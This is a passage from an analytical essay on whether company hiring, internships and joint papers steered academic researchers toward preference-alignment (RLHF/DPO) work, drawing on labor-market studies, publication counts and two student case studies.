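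If academics had their own reasons to take up preference alignment, most interns should have published on the subject before a company hired them, and professors who never worked with a company should have turned to it at the same time as those who did. Joint papers should often begin with the academic's question. Houssard cites research on other fields, where scientific motives drove most collaborations with industry. Some academics in those fields reused data from a finished partnership for purely academic work.

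This view's most distinctive prediction is about compute grants. If researchers settled for post-training because they couldn't afford anything bigger, free compute should lead some grant winners to try pre-training, while unsuccessful applicants would stay with DPO. If donors were steering research, winners would instead move toward whatever the donor wanted. The test works only where those two directions differ, so grants reserved for post-training research would provide little evidence.

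If academics had their own reasons to take up preference alignment, those who founded start-ups would likely be selling what their laboratories had already developed, and department colleagues who own no shares in them would likely be publishing on similar questions.

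## Did RLHF experience become a hiring credential, and did students choose topics to earn it?

Hiring can affect more students than internships or compute grants can, because nearly all students will need a job. If hiring steered academics toward preference alignment, employers must have treated RLHF experience as a hiring credential, meaning evidence that a candidate could do the job, and students must have known this in time to choose a topic because of it. There is good evidence that employers paid for the experience in 2023, but very little that students planned around it, and most of that little would look the same if students had not considered employers at all.

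### The job market in 2023

Nathan Lambert spent the first eight months of 2023 setting up an RLHF pipeline at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and then looked for a new job. That October, he posted *The AI research job market shit show (and my experience)* in his newsletter, Interconnects, and went through the employers he had considered.

| Employer | What it wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
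| Google DeepMind | RLHF specialists for several teams | He withdrew |
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | Help with RLHF, which it had taken up late | Offer, which he accepted |
| Scale AI | Research on RLHF to go with its business of selling training data | Verbal offer |
| Mosaic, by then part of Databricks | RLHF that was easy to use | Offer |
| Contextual AI | A mix of technical work and writing | Verbal offer |
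| Cohere for AI | A reinforcement learning person for a small research team | Rejected him after interviews |
| Meta's Llama team | Work on open models | Rejected him after interviews |
| OpenAI | Little, as it already had many RLHF experts | He hardly tried |
| Anthropic | Few researchers, as it seemed content with its RLHF tools | A half-hearted attempt |

Many of the companies Lambert talked to were building their first RLHF team. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the most experience with it, seemed to need him least. So RLHF experience was most valuable at companies that were catching up, and even there it didn't guarantee a job. Lambert thought few people had done RLHF and expected that to change within six months.

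Lambert also reported that the best offers to new PhDs rose from $500,000 or $600,000 a year before ChatGPT to nearly $850,000 by October 2023. These figures come from one well-connected person and cover only the best candidates. He added that pay was rising for everyone else too, provided they could express "a vague interest in GenAI". If that was enough, students didn't need to write a paper on RLHF to get higher pay.

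The interviews tested general knowledge of language models. Lambert advised candidates to know exactly how attention works (the operation by which a model relates each word to the others), how to train on several processors at once and how to estimate memory use. Many companies looked at the code and models he had released, which he found easier to discuss than "messy research projects". He had learned RLHF by doing it at a company. Publishing a variant of DPO would have shown that a doctoral student understood the loss function, but not necessarily that they could collect preference data or fix a training run that was going wrong.

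### What employers wanted later

Demand for RLHF experience continued into 2024. Sebastian Ruder, a language researcher who had just joined Cohere, wrote in NLP News' *Thoughts on the 2024 AI Job Market* that hands-on experience with preference tuning and alignment could be invaluable for a career. But he meant experience gained by joining a start-up instead of doing a PhD. He advised academics to work on unexplored directions, many of which need less computing power. Students who followed this advice would have either left university to learn preference tuning or stayed and studied something else.

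By January 2026, Lambert was hiring for his post-training team at Ai2. He announced in Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs* that the team wanted one engineer and one researcher, ideally both with a PhD or a similar number of years in technology. He says junior engineers need an almost fanatical obsession with making progress, and junior researchers need the habit of backing up their claims. He counts it against junior researchers if they are a middle author on too many papers. He recommends contributing to open-source code and writing well, and says that one excellent blog post can show real understanding.

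Lambert noticed one of Ai2's recent hires through the hire's own blog and reputation, and another through a cold email with blog posts and code. He doesn't mention papers on preference alignment as an advantage, even though he was hiring for post-training. This is only one manager at a nonprofit, and large companies may use simpler filters. Still, his approach fits his forecast that RLHF experience would soon stop being rare. A student who began a PhD in 2023 to earn the credential would have graduated after it had lost much of its value.

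Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) point out in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* that industry job advertisements for research scientists often list publications in general as a preferred qualification. They also measured how much difference a publication makes.

### What an accepted paper is worth

Miserocchi and colleagues collected papers from 89 computer science conferences and matched about 150,000 of the authors to their online professional profiles. Three years after finishing a PhD, 5% of the 2005 graduates and 11% of the 2020 graduates were working at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM. The share in tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%.

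Each additional AI paper that students published before finishing a PhD was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point higher chance of starting at a top firm, an increase of about 9% over the average chance. Papers in other areas of computer science were associated with academic jobs instead. But people who want to work at Google may both write more AI papers and apply there more often, so these figures don't show that the papers got anyone hired.

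To separate the two, the economists used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Referees score papers from 1 to 10. ICLR accepted over 80% of papers averaging above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5, but between those scores the decision depended a good deal on which editor handled the paper. When NeurIPS had some papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second review rejected 60% of the papers the first had accepted.

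So some accepted and rejected authors had written equally good papers and differed mainly in luck. The study covers about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. For the main estimates, the economists left out anyone who was at a top firm the year before and compared how the two groups' jobs changed:

$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}})$$

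Here $A$ is the share of accepted authors working at a top firm, and $R$ is the weighted share among rejected authors. A rejected author whose paper and background implied a probability $p$ of acceptance gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$, so someone with a 75% chance has a weight of 3 and someone with a 20% chance has a weight of 1/4. The weights make the rejected group resemble the accepted one in referee scores, age, education and earlier jobs.

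An acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. The increase was largest for students and postdocs, reaching 9.4 points in the third year, and was about 2 points for other academics. Without the weights, only about 6.8% of accepted authors moved to top firms, compared with 4.4% of rejected authors, a relative difference of 54%.

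The weights didn't remove every difference, as accepted papers still scored 0.38 points higher on average. Some of the effect may also come from attending the conference, where companies pay up to $100,000 for a booth and often hold recruiting events. Students and postdocs with an accepted paper were about 1 percentage point more likely to join one of the smaller sponsors within a year, but no more likely to join companies that sponsored ICLR only in other years.

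The benefit of an accepted paper also differed by gender. Among students and postdocs, men became more likely to work at top firms. Women saw no lasting increase in top-firm employment, but were 7 percentage points more likely to have a tenure-track job one to two years later. A paper can therefore be a credential for universities as well as companies.

This is strong evidence that publishing helps people get company jobs, but it applies to every topic at ICLR. Most of the AI papers in the data predate the rise of language models, the job histories end in 2023, and the six top firms don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. More importantly, accepted and rejected authors had all chosen their topics before they heard from ICLR, so comparing them can't show why they chose those topics. A student who wanted a job at Google in 2019 had a reason to get a paper into ICLR, but a paper on image recognition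 might have helped as much as one on RLHF.

### Papers written before a move

The closest thing to evidence that researchers write for employers is a change in their output just before they switch jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who moved to top firms increased their output more steeply before the move, especially in AI, than people who moved to tenure-track posts. The economists suggest that companies may pick the most productive AI researchers, or that researchers may write more AI papers because they expect companies to recruit them.

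The records alone can't settle this, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each student publishes either one or three AI papers a year, at random and with equal probability, and Google hires only students who have just published three. On average, its recruits published three papers in the year Google hired them and two the year before. Their output seems to rise before they are hired, though none of them worked harder or changed topic.

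Now suppose the members of another group each publish two papers a year until they decide to apply to Google, when they rush out a third. Their average also goes from two to three, even though they responded to demand and the first group's increase came from selection.

After the move to industry, people's publications fell by about 57% over five years relative to those of people who took tenure-track jobs. The fall was about 46% for AI papers and 65% for other papers. The economists estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year, though they warn that this figure is too high if people had been writing extra papers to get hired. Hiring can therefore both raise and lower the number of academic papers on a topic, because students may write papers on RLHF to attract a company and then stop publishing once they join it.

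Another study of job moves found no extra rise in output before academics left for companies. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers by linking their papers to US Census Bureau records of jobs and pay. In the three years before the move, the output of academics who left for companies followed much the same path as that of academics of the same age and field who moved to another university.

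The difference may come from who was in each study. Many in Miserocchi and colleagues' comparison were starting their first job after a degree, while Akcigit and colleagues relied on payroll records, which miss some students on stipends. Students may be the ones who write more before a move, either because they are trying to get hired or because companies hire them after a productive year. But the studies also used different time windows and comparison groups, so this is only a guess. Neither study examined whether people changed topic before they moved.

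### The pay gap is older than ChatGPT

Students had a financial reason to care what companies wanted. Akcigit and colleagues found that the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. The best-paid 1% in universities earned $301,000 in 2001 and $392,000 in 2021. The gap between the two groups grew about fivefold, to roughly $1.5 million, while the same gap among scientists in general grew by 75%.

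For most people the pay difference was much smaller. Between 2011 and 2021, men doing AI research earned an average of $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000. Average pay for academic AI researchers fell 22% after inflation from 2001 to 2021. Akcigit and colleagues think this is mostly because the growing field took in more PhD students and part-time teachers, who earn less than professors.

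These figures and the ICLR results give a rough estimate of what an acceptance is worth. Averaged over the years after the conference, an acceptance raised a student or postdoc's chance of working at a top firm by 5.7 percentage points. If moving to a top firm added $65,000 a year, the average gap for men, the acceptance would be worth about $3,700 a year in expected pay. If the move added $1.5 million, the gap at the very top, it would be worth about $85,000. The true value for most students is probably between the two, because top firms pay more than the average company and hardly any students will ever earn $1.9 million. That gives students a good reason to finish a paper, but it gives them a reason to choose RLHF as the topic only if RLHF papers raise expected pay more than papers on other parts of AI.

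Akcigit and colleagues' data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the gap had been growing for about a decade by then. Top pay began rising sharply around the time of AlexNet in 2012. Moves by academics under 40 to large, long-established companies increased by 46% after 2017, the year Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. The share of new PhDs going to companies had also risen sharply by 2020.

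The general appeal of company pay was already strong in 2019, so it can't explain why preference alignment took off in 2023. Those who think hiring steered students' choice of topics can answer that ChatGPT changed which skills companies paid for. Students who already wanted company jobs would then have moved to the skills in demand, much as they might have moved into image recognition after AlexNet.

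This answer is plausible, but it explains a move into language models better than a move into preference alignment. In October 2023, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that jobs in generative AI were plentiful while everything else was "on ice (but thawing)". Someone training robot arms, like the imaginary Ana, had reason to worry about finding a job, but someone testing chatbots or making them run faster already worked in generative AI and had much less to gain by switching to RLHF.

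### A different result from France

Boutros, Diodati and colleagues (2025), in *Does Training in AI Affect PhD Students' Careers?*, studied 35,492 people who completed science and engineering PhDs in France between 2010 and 2018. They compared students who had trained in AI with similar students who had not. AI training was not associated with a higher chance of a research career. Computer scientists with AI training were less likely than those without it to end up in private research organizations.

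This seems to contradict the American evidence that AI papers lead to jobs at Google, probably partly because the studies counted different things. The French study looked at training, while Miserocchi and colleagues looked at publications, which only some trained students have. A French graduate who joined a bank or a software company to build products also wouldn't count as working in private research, however much the employer valued AI. France had fewer large AI laboratories at the time, and Mistral did not exist yet. Still, the French result is a reason not to assume that AI skills lead to research jobs everywhere. If students in France took up AI to get into company laboratories, it was a poor choice for many of them.

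Boutros and colleagues also found that AI-trained students who stayed in research tended to keep publishing on AI. If the same is true of preference alignment, a student who took it up for a job in 2023 could still be working on it years later, after employers had moved on. That possibility weakens the idea that academics with company ties would be the first to leave the topic when demand fell. Those who stayed might have chosen it for its own sake, or for a job and then found it hard to switch topics.

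### What is known about students' reasons

Lambert noticed in October 2023 that the number of RLHF preprints had grown a lot since August. He wrote in Interconnects that he expected new graduate students to add to it as they explored the research ideas ChatGPT had prompted. He gave those ideas as the reason for the papers even though his post was about how much companies would pay for RLHF experience. However, he didn't survey any students about why they chose their topics.

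He already had a background in reinforcement learning when companies started to want it, so they seem to have selected him for skills he had more than they steered him toward those skills. In the same post he said that people had come to take reinforcement learning far more seriously over the previous two years, mostly because of RLHF. But he learned RLHF itself while working for a company, which had a say in what he did.

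DPO and a few other well-known preference papers would be weak evidence that preference alignment was a good credential, even if most of the researchers who wrote them now work at AI companies. A paper becomes well known partly because companies use it, so this sample would favor the people companies most wanted to hire and leave out students whose variants of DPO nobody noticed. It also couldn't show whether the same researchers would have received the same offers for work on another topic, or whether they had thought about jobs when they chose this one. A fairer test would compare the later jobs of everyone who submitted a preference paper to one conference with those of everyone who submitted a paper on another language-model topic, including people whose papers were rejected.

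Reports from universities show companies competing for students but give little information about how students choose topics. In *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025), Henry Hoffman, the computer science chair at the University of Chicago, described a star student with no work experience who had left the PhD program for a "high six-figure" job at ByteDance. PhD students live on about $40,000 a year, which makes the decision easy to understand. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, sees little reason for students to finish a PhD if they don't want to be professors and have an offer to do modeling research at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini team.

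Students who leave early also stop writing university papers. If the students who care most about company jobs leave first, those who stay and publish on preference alignment may care less about those jobs than the average student in their starting cohort. Some professors now consider the chance of early departure when they admit students. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Naomi Saphra, an incoming professor at Boston University, had to weigh whether applicants in language processing would stay or soon leave for a company.

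Applications to Chicago's computer science PhD program have risen by about 12% in a few years, according to Hoffman. High pay probably drew some of these applicants to the field. But students who cared only about money could have worked on many subjects besides RLHF. Sternlicht notes that hedge funds were offering new PhDs in AI, mathematics and related fields $1 million or more.

### When professors leave too

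Companies were hiring professors long before ChatGPT, but reports from 2026 describe professors leaving faster. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, lists several who left that year. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta in July. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, who had worked on reinforcement learning for small open models, joined Google DeepMind in March on academic leave. Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley described a sharp increase in departures and said the knock-on effects were much worse than most people realize.

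爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, repeats The Atlantic's rough count of more than 80 current or former professors working at four leading AI companies. Two academics at Stanford and the University of Texas write in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) that friends and colleagues from both universities are among those who have left.

Companies were clearly hiring for more than experience with reward models, so RLHF can explain only a small part of their recruitment. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors between May and July to study AI's effect on jobs. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, announced minutes after winning the most prestigious prize in his field that he would join OpenAI's safety division.

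Professors also move to companies for computing power. When Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined DeepMind, she said she needed data, computing power and a budget to research the safety of the most advanced systems. She seems to have moved to keep working on a topic she had already chosen.

These departures came too late to cause the surge in papers in 2023 and 2024, but they could affect what universities study next because they leave fewer professors to supervise students. The direct loss looks small. If each of the 80 professors had produced one PhD a year, the loss would be 80 PhDs a year, compared with the 4,854 AI-related PhDs that American universities awarded in computer science and mathematics in 2022. The loss would be greater in the few departments the companies recruit from most, and it would matter more if the companies mainly hired people who know post-training.

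In that case, hiring would work against industrial selection, in which company money helps favored academics train more successors. In the earlier example, that money raised preference alignment's share of professors from 10% to 25% in a generation. The share reaches only 14% if companies hire half of the favored professors before those professors train successors, and it stays at 10% if companies hire two thirds.

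Some professors used to split their time between a company and a university, which let them keep training students. Sternlicht's interviewees disagreed about whether this has become less common. Anasse Bari of New York University thinks it has, because companies now offer millions of dollars to people who commit full-time. Academic leave could also bring people back with knowledge that universities lack, but Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. Research on earlier departures gives him some support. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of AI researchers who left universities for companies were still in industry five years later.

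## Do internships and joint papers carry company topics into universities?

Most interns return to their universities, so internships could bring company topics onto campus more directly than permanent jobs can. Internships are also common. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of big technology companies' role in language research, looked up people who published at ACL in 2022. Among student authors with information online, 74% had held a company internship or won a company scholarship, with 81% in the United States and 65% in Europe. The true shares are probably lower, because students who have held internships have more reason to put a CV online.

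### How an internship works

An internship usually starts when a company research team has a problem to work on and room for another person. A student applies, and one of the team's researchers becomes the student's host. The two agree on a project, which normally fits the team's plans. The student may have a lot of influence over the project, especially if the team chose them for their earlier papers.

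The student then spends about three months at the company. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (Patel, Rexford and colleagues, 2019) draws on a year of interviews with academics, company researchers and officials. It describes the internship as short enough for professors to weigh the benefits against the distraction from the PhD. The student works with the company's processors, data and engineers, which few universities could match.

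Joseph Huang, who directs research initiatives at Stanford's computer science department, explains in his slides *PhD students working in industry as a part of their PhD studies* that interns are employees, so the company also owns everything they develop. It can therefore decide whether a paper, the code or the data becomes public, and companies normally review a paper before an intern submits it.

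After an internship, a student can build on whatever the company has published but loses access to its internal data and unreleased models. Some topics are therefore much easier to continue at university than others. A student can keep testing a variant of DPO on an open model, but one who spent the summer improving a company's private reward model may have to start again. In either case, Huang expects some of what the student learned to influence the rest of the PhD.

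Some students were already staying at companies past the three-month limit in 2019. Patel and colleagues described interns who stayed on as contractors, often to finish their work, and company staff who helped supervise PhDs. They warned that a student's degree could come to depend on staying on good terms with a company. They had also heard of students who complained that their advisers spent too little time with them because the students weren't working on company problems. They thought other students might take up such problems to get more of an adviser's time.

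That would be steering, and it would reach students who had never worked for a company. But the evidence was anecdotal and was collected before most academics had heard of RLHF. Patel and colleagues had no measurements of how often this happened. They also thought companies could improve academic research by pointing out important problems that professors didn't know about.

### Counting who writes with whom

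The most detailed figures on joint papers (those with at least one university author and one company author) come from *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023). The researchers searched 418,000 computer science and statistics preprints posted between January 2018 and 7 September 2023, and kept the 16,979 whose title or abstract contained one of twelve terms, such as "language model", "BERT" or "ChatGPT". One of them read a random sample of 169 of these and found that 91% were definitely about language models.

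The researchers assigned topics using software that turns each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar abstracts get similar numbers. They used these numbers to sort the papers into 40 clusters. They then had GPT-4 propose a name for each cluster, and read 25 papers from each to check that the papers belonged together and the name fitted.

To identify affiliations, the researchers searched the start of each paper for email addresses and found a usable one in 83% of papers. Two researchers manually sorted the 329 email domains that appeared on at least ten papers, classing 280 as academic, 41 as companies and eight as neither. The 321 academic and company institutions accounted for 11,627 papers.

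| Share of language-model papers | 2018–2022 | January–September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Microsoft | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Amazon | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| These four companies together | 19.3% | 13.0% |
| Ten fastest-growing institutions, all universities or institutes in Asia | 9.1% | 16.4% |
| Top ten US universities | 18.8% | 18.0% |

Movva and colleagues picked these ten institutions because they had grown the most, which exaggerates the Asian increase. Still, all ten were in Asia, and the four institutions whose shares fell most were the four big companies. Companies were writing a smaller share of the literature as more academics began contributing to it. Movva and colleagues suggest that the companies may have become more secretive or cut back on basic research. A company can do both while still hiring as many people who know RLHF as it can, so the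 smaller share doesn't mean that companies had lost interest in the subject.

Many of the academics were newcomers. In 2023, half of first authors on language-model papers had never co-written a preprint on language processing. Among last authors, who are usually more senior, the share of newcomers rose from 29% in 2022 to 39% in 2023. Professors don't do summer internships, so internships can't directly explain why so many senior people arrived at once.

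### Are joint papers on companies' topics?

Movva and colleagues also compared the topics of joint papers, papers with only company authors and papers with only academic authors. For each group, they calculated the share of papers on each of the 40 topics and adjusted it for the topic's share of papers overall. They then used rank correlation to check whether the three groups ranked the topics similarly. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

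| Groups compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Joint and company-only | 0.66 |
| Joint and academic-only | −0.87 |
| Company-only and academic-only | −0.92 |

Joint and company papers both favored efficiency, translation and models that handle images as well as text, and both had relatively little on misinformation, bias or the inner workings of models. Movva and colleagues call this similarity natural because many joint papers come from PhD interns and student researchers, and a company's priorities may have more influence in that setting.

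On a quick reading, −0.87 suggests that academics who work with companies give up nearly everything academics otherwise study. Much of that figure comes from the method. The average that the groups are compared with is made up of the groups themselves, so if some are above it on a topic, others have to be below it:

$$w_A(a - m) + w_J(j - m) + w_C(c - m) = 0$$

Here $a$, $j$ and $c$ are one topic's shares of academic-only, joint and company-only papers, and $m$ is its share of all three groups combined. The weights $w_A$, $w_J$ and $w_C$ are the groups' shares of the literature, about 0.68, 0.17 and 0.15. With only two groups, the correlation would always be −1 unless their topic shares were identical.

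Suppose translation makes up 2% of academic papers, 3% of joint papers and 4% of company papers. Joint papers are halfway between the other two, but the average across all papers is only 2.47% because most papers are academic. Dividing the three shares by that average gives 0.81, 1.21 and 1.62. Joint papers then appear to be on the companies' side because both are above 1.

The correlations show that joint papers tilt toward companies' topics compared with the average paper, but the tilt could be slight. If joint papers were halfway between company and academic papers on all 40 topics, their correlation would be 1 with company papers and −1 with academic ones. Both correlations would be the same if the joint papers' mix of topics were 80% academic and 20% company, and the signs would change only if the company part fell below about 18%.

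*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) examined 20,549 papers from two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. The content of the 1,919 joint papers was not significantly different from that of the others. Yamauchi and Katsurai also conclude that academics led most of the collaborations, since they were usually the first authors. But interns often give their university as their affiliation, so some of these first authors may have been on a company's payroll when they wrote the paper.

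Any tilt could also come from selection, if companies that want faster models look for professors who already work on efficiency.

### A ceiling of about one in five

The same data give a rough limit on how much joint papers could have carried company topics into universities. Movva and colleagues found a company author on 32% of papers and an academic author on 85%. These shares add up to 117%, so about 17% of papers had both. That is about one in five of the papers with an academic author. A direct count gives a similar result, with 2,084 joint papers among the 11,627.

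This is the maximum share of academics' papers whose topic could have come from a company co-author. The real share must be lower, because academics suggested some of the topics themselves. But the maximum doesn't account for later influence. If a student returns from an internship and writes more papers on the same subject with only university co-authors, those papers aren't included, and neither are similar papers by academics who copy the student.

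Other counts put the ceiling somewhat higher.

| Papers counted | Joint, as a share of all papers | Joint, as a share of papers with an academic author | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2018–2023 | 18% | 21% | Movva and colleagues |
| Language processing, 2000–2024 | 25% | 26% | *Conflicts of Interest* |
| AI preprints, 2021–2025 | 26% | 29% | *Structural shifts* |

The second row comes from *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which found a company author on 16,226 of 58,687 papers. Only 1,574 of those 16,226 had no academic author. The third row comes from *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* and is rough because software couldn't classify many of the papers. The figure includes an estimate for these, based on reading 50 of them for each year.

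Movva and colleagues' method probably misses some joint papers. It excludes companies with fewer than ten papers, including many start-ups, and it counts a paper as purely academic if the only address listed is an intern's university. Three in ten may therefore be a safer upper limit for the share of joint papers than one in five.

None of these figures covers preference alignment specifically. The closest of the 40 topics, "Human Feedback & Interaction", had 247 papers and combined training on human feedback with research on how people use computers. The data end about three months after the DPO paper appeared. Joint papers could be more common in preference alignment than in other topics, because companies had the large models and the experience, or less common, because DPO let academics do the research without companies' help.

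### The share of joint papers stayed flat

In *Structural shifts*, the number of AI preprints with both academic and company authors rose from 2,528 in 2021 to 7,441 in 2025, before any correction for unclassified papers. The total number of AI preprints also grew, and joint papers remained between 15% and 25% of it in most months. If collaboration had driven the surge, one might expect that share to have risen after ChatGPT.

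Xia and colleagues suggest that rising collaboration with industry helped universities overtake companies in language-model research. Collaboration may have increased the number of joint papers, but their share stayed constant, and collaboration can't explain why purely academic papers multiplied as well. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that the joint share at AAAI and IJCAI rose from about 2017 until 2020 or 2021 and was falling by 2022 and 2023, when preference alignment was taking off.

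The *Structural shifts* study also asks whether joint papers are rarer than chance would produce. Its collaboration index divides the observed share of joint papers by the share one would expect if authors picked their co-authors at random. For a paper with $k$ authors, when a share $p$ of all authors work for companies and everyone else is an academic, the chance of getting both kinds is

$$P(\text{joint}) = 1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

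With $p = 0.3$ and five authors, 83% of papers should be joint. If only 20% are, the index is 0.24. The study found monthly values of about 0.23 to 0.37 from 2021 to 2025, excluding an incomplete final month. Correcting for unclassified papers raises the range to about 0.33 to 0.47. The index did not trend upward in language processing or machine learning.

A value below 1 is unsurprising because people mostly write with their immediate colleagues, and two departments of the same university would probably score below 1 too. The study attributes the low values to a gap in computing power that keeps academics out of company research, but it doesn't test this explanation, and the index was already low in 2021. The flat trend is more useful because it counts against the idea that academics entered the field mainly by writing papers with companies, though a few influential joint papers could still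 have set topics for everyone else.

### Two students before and after

Tracking individual students gives more direct evidence. Two well-known preference papers from January 2024 each have a PhD student as first author, and each student wrote the paper while working at a company.

| | Haoran Xu, Johns Hopkins University | Weizhe Yuan, New York University |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work | Machine translation across many languages | Automatic scoring of generated text |
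| Position | Microsoft intern, May 2023 to August 2024 | Visiting researcher at Meta from September 2023 |
| Preference paper | *Contrastive Preference Optimization* | *Self-Rewarding Language Models* |
| Later work | Post-training and coding agents, as a Microsoft employee | More self-training methods, with Meta co-authors |

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) states in a footnote that the work was done during an internship at Microsoft. Six of its eight authors were at Johns Hopkins and two were at Microsoft. They wanted a fairly small language model to translate as well as GPT-4. For each sentence, the team compared a human translation, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA, a model Xu had already built. Two automatic scoring programs rated all three, and the team used the best and worst as a preference pair. The human translation often scored lower than a model's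 because it was less complete or not as good.

They then trained ALMA on the pairs with a simplified DPO. DPO's frozen copy of the model doubles the memory needed. The new method, CPO, drops the copy and adds a term that rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a high probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

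In the earlier worked example, two models had the same DPO loss although one was much less likely to give the preferred answer. CPO's second term addresses this weakness. With $\beta = 0.5$, CPO's loss is 2.14 for the model that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.10, and 3.06 for the model that gives them 0.08 and 0.04, so training now favors the first model.

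It is unclear whether Microsoft gave Xu this topic. By Xu's account, a 2022 internship at Meta was already about translation, and the one at Microsoft was about translation with large language models, so only the method changed. DPO had come out of Stanford in the month Xu joined Microsoft, and Xu turned this academic idea into a new method while working on the company's translation project. Microsoft may have encouraged this, but Xu could have found DPO just as easily in Baltimore.

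The method did spread outside the company. The team released its code and models, and *InPars+* (2025) used CPO to train a model for search systems, a different field. Xu, however, joined Microsoft to work on post-training after finishing the PhD in 2024, rather than returning to a university career. The internship may have led Xu from translation to post-training, but by then the change affected Microsoft's research rather than the university's.

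Yuan's position at Meta is harder to call an internship. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), Yuan and two co-authors list both Meta and New York University as affiliations. Yuan's web page gives the position as visiting researcher and names two PhD advisers, Kyunghyun Cho of New York University and Jason Weston, who is one of those two co-authors. Jingtong Su, another PhD student at the university, also had a long stay at Meta, as a visiting researcher for two years. Su works on the reliability of models, including their safety and interpretability.

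Yuan and colleagues trained a model on its own feedback. The model writes four answers to a new prompt and grades each out of five. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, the team trains the model on such pairs with DPO, and the process repeats with the improved model. They started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, 3,200 public examples of instructions and answers, and 1,630 examples of grading. GPT-4 rated the new model's answers better than those of GPT-4 Turbo, a strong model at the time, in 10% of comparisons after the first stage, 15% after the second and 20% after the third.

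Yuan had worked on using models to judge text before arriving at Meta. Earlier papers include BARTScore, a 2021 method that scores text with a language model. The publication list *Weizhe Yuan* also includes "Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment", which appeared at ICLR in 2024. Most of that work probably predates Meta too, since ICLR's deadline was in September 2023, the month Yuan arrived. Yuan seems to have brought the idea of using a model as a judge, and Meta seems to have provided the colleagues and the means to train a model that few university groups could handle.

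This looks more like selection than steering, but Weston was an adviser, so it is hard to say what Yuan would have done without Meta. The work also continued at Meta. Weston and two other Meta researchers from the first paper co-wrote a later version, in which the model also judges its own judgments, according to the ACL Anthology's page *Weizhe Yuan*.

Other researchers could study the question without a 70-billion-parameter model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies it mathematically. It uses a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. A company's paper can influence what people who have never worked there study, and counts of joint papers don't measure that influence.

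If companies steer students' research, the effect should show up in what students write after they stop working with the company, but Xu took a job there and Yuan kept writing with it, so neither case can show this. Two successful papers are also a poor sample because they leave out interns who spent the summer on RLHF and then returned to their earlier topics. A better test would be to follow all the interns from one year whose hosts worked on a different subject from the interns' earlier papers, and count how many were still writing about the host's subject two years later without company co-authors.

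### Fellowships with safety as the aim

Some companies now offer internship-like programs explicitly about safety. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors. They can work remotely or in a shared office in Berkeley, and OpenAI expects each to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

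OpenAI's priorities include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and serious misuse. Preference alignment isn't listed by name, though "scalable mitigations" could cover some of it. Fellows receive credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. They can therefore test a finished model more easily than they can study how OpenAI trains one, so the program would be a poor way to teach outsiders the company's post-training methods.

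OpenAI's fellowship could influence what fellows study, because the company published its priorities before applications closed and applicants had good reason to match them. But some fellows had probably already been working on those subjects for years.

OpenAI may also have wanted the good publicity that comes from paying outsiders for safety research. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* points out that the company announced the program on social media hours after *The New Yorker* reported that it had dissolved two of its safety teams. The article is very unlikely to have prompted the program, which would have taken longer than that to plan. If publicity were the main aim, OpenAI would care less about which safety topics the fellows chose than a team seeking help with its product would.

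Other companies run similar schemes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes an Anthropic program that gives fellows funding, mentors and computing power. Its fellows usually publish their research. Google places students on research teams for several months, and some of them work on safety without calling it alignment. OpenAI's fellowship started too late to explain the rapid move into preference alignment in 2023 and 2024. If these schemes grow, they could draw students away from that topic and toward testing models and overseeing agents.

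## Do compute grants decide what academics study?

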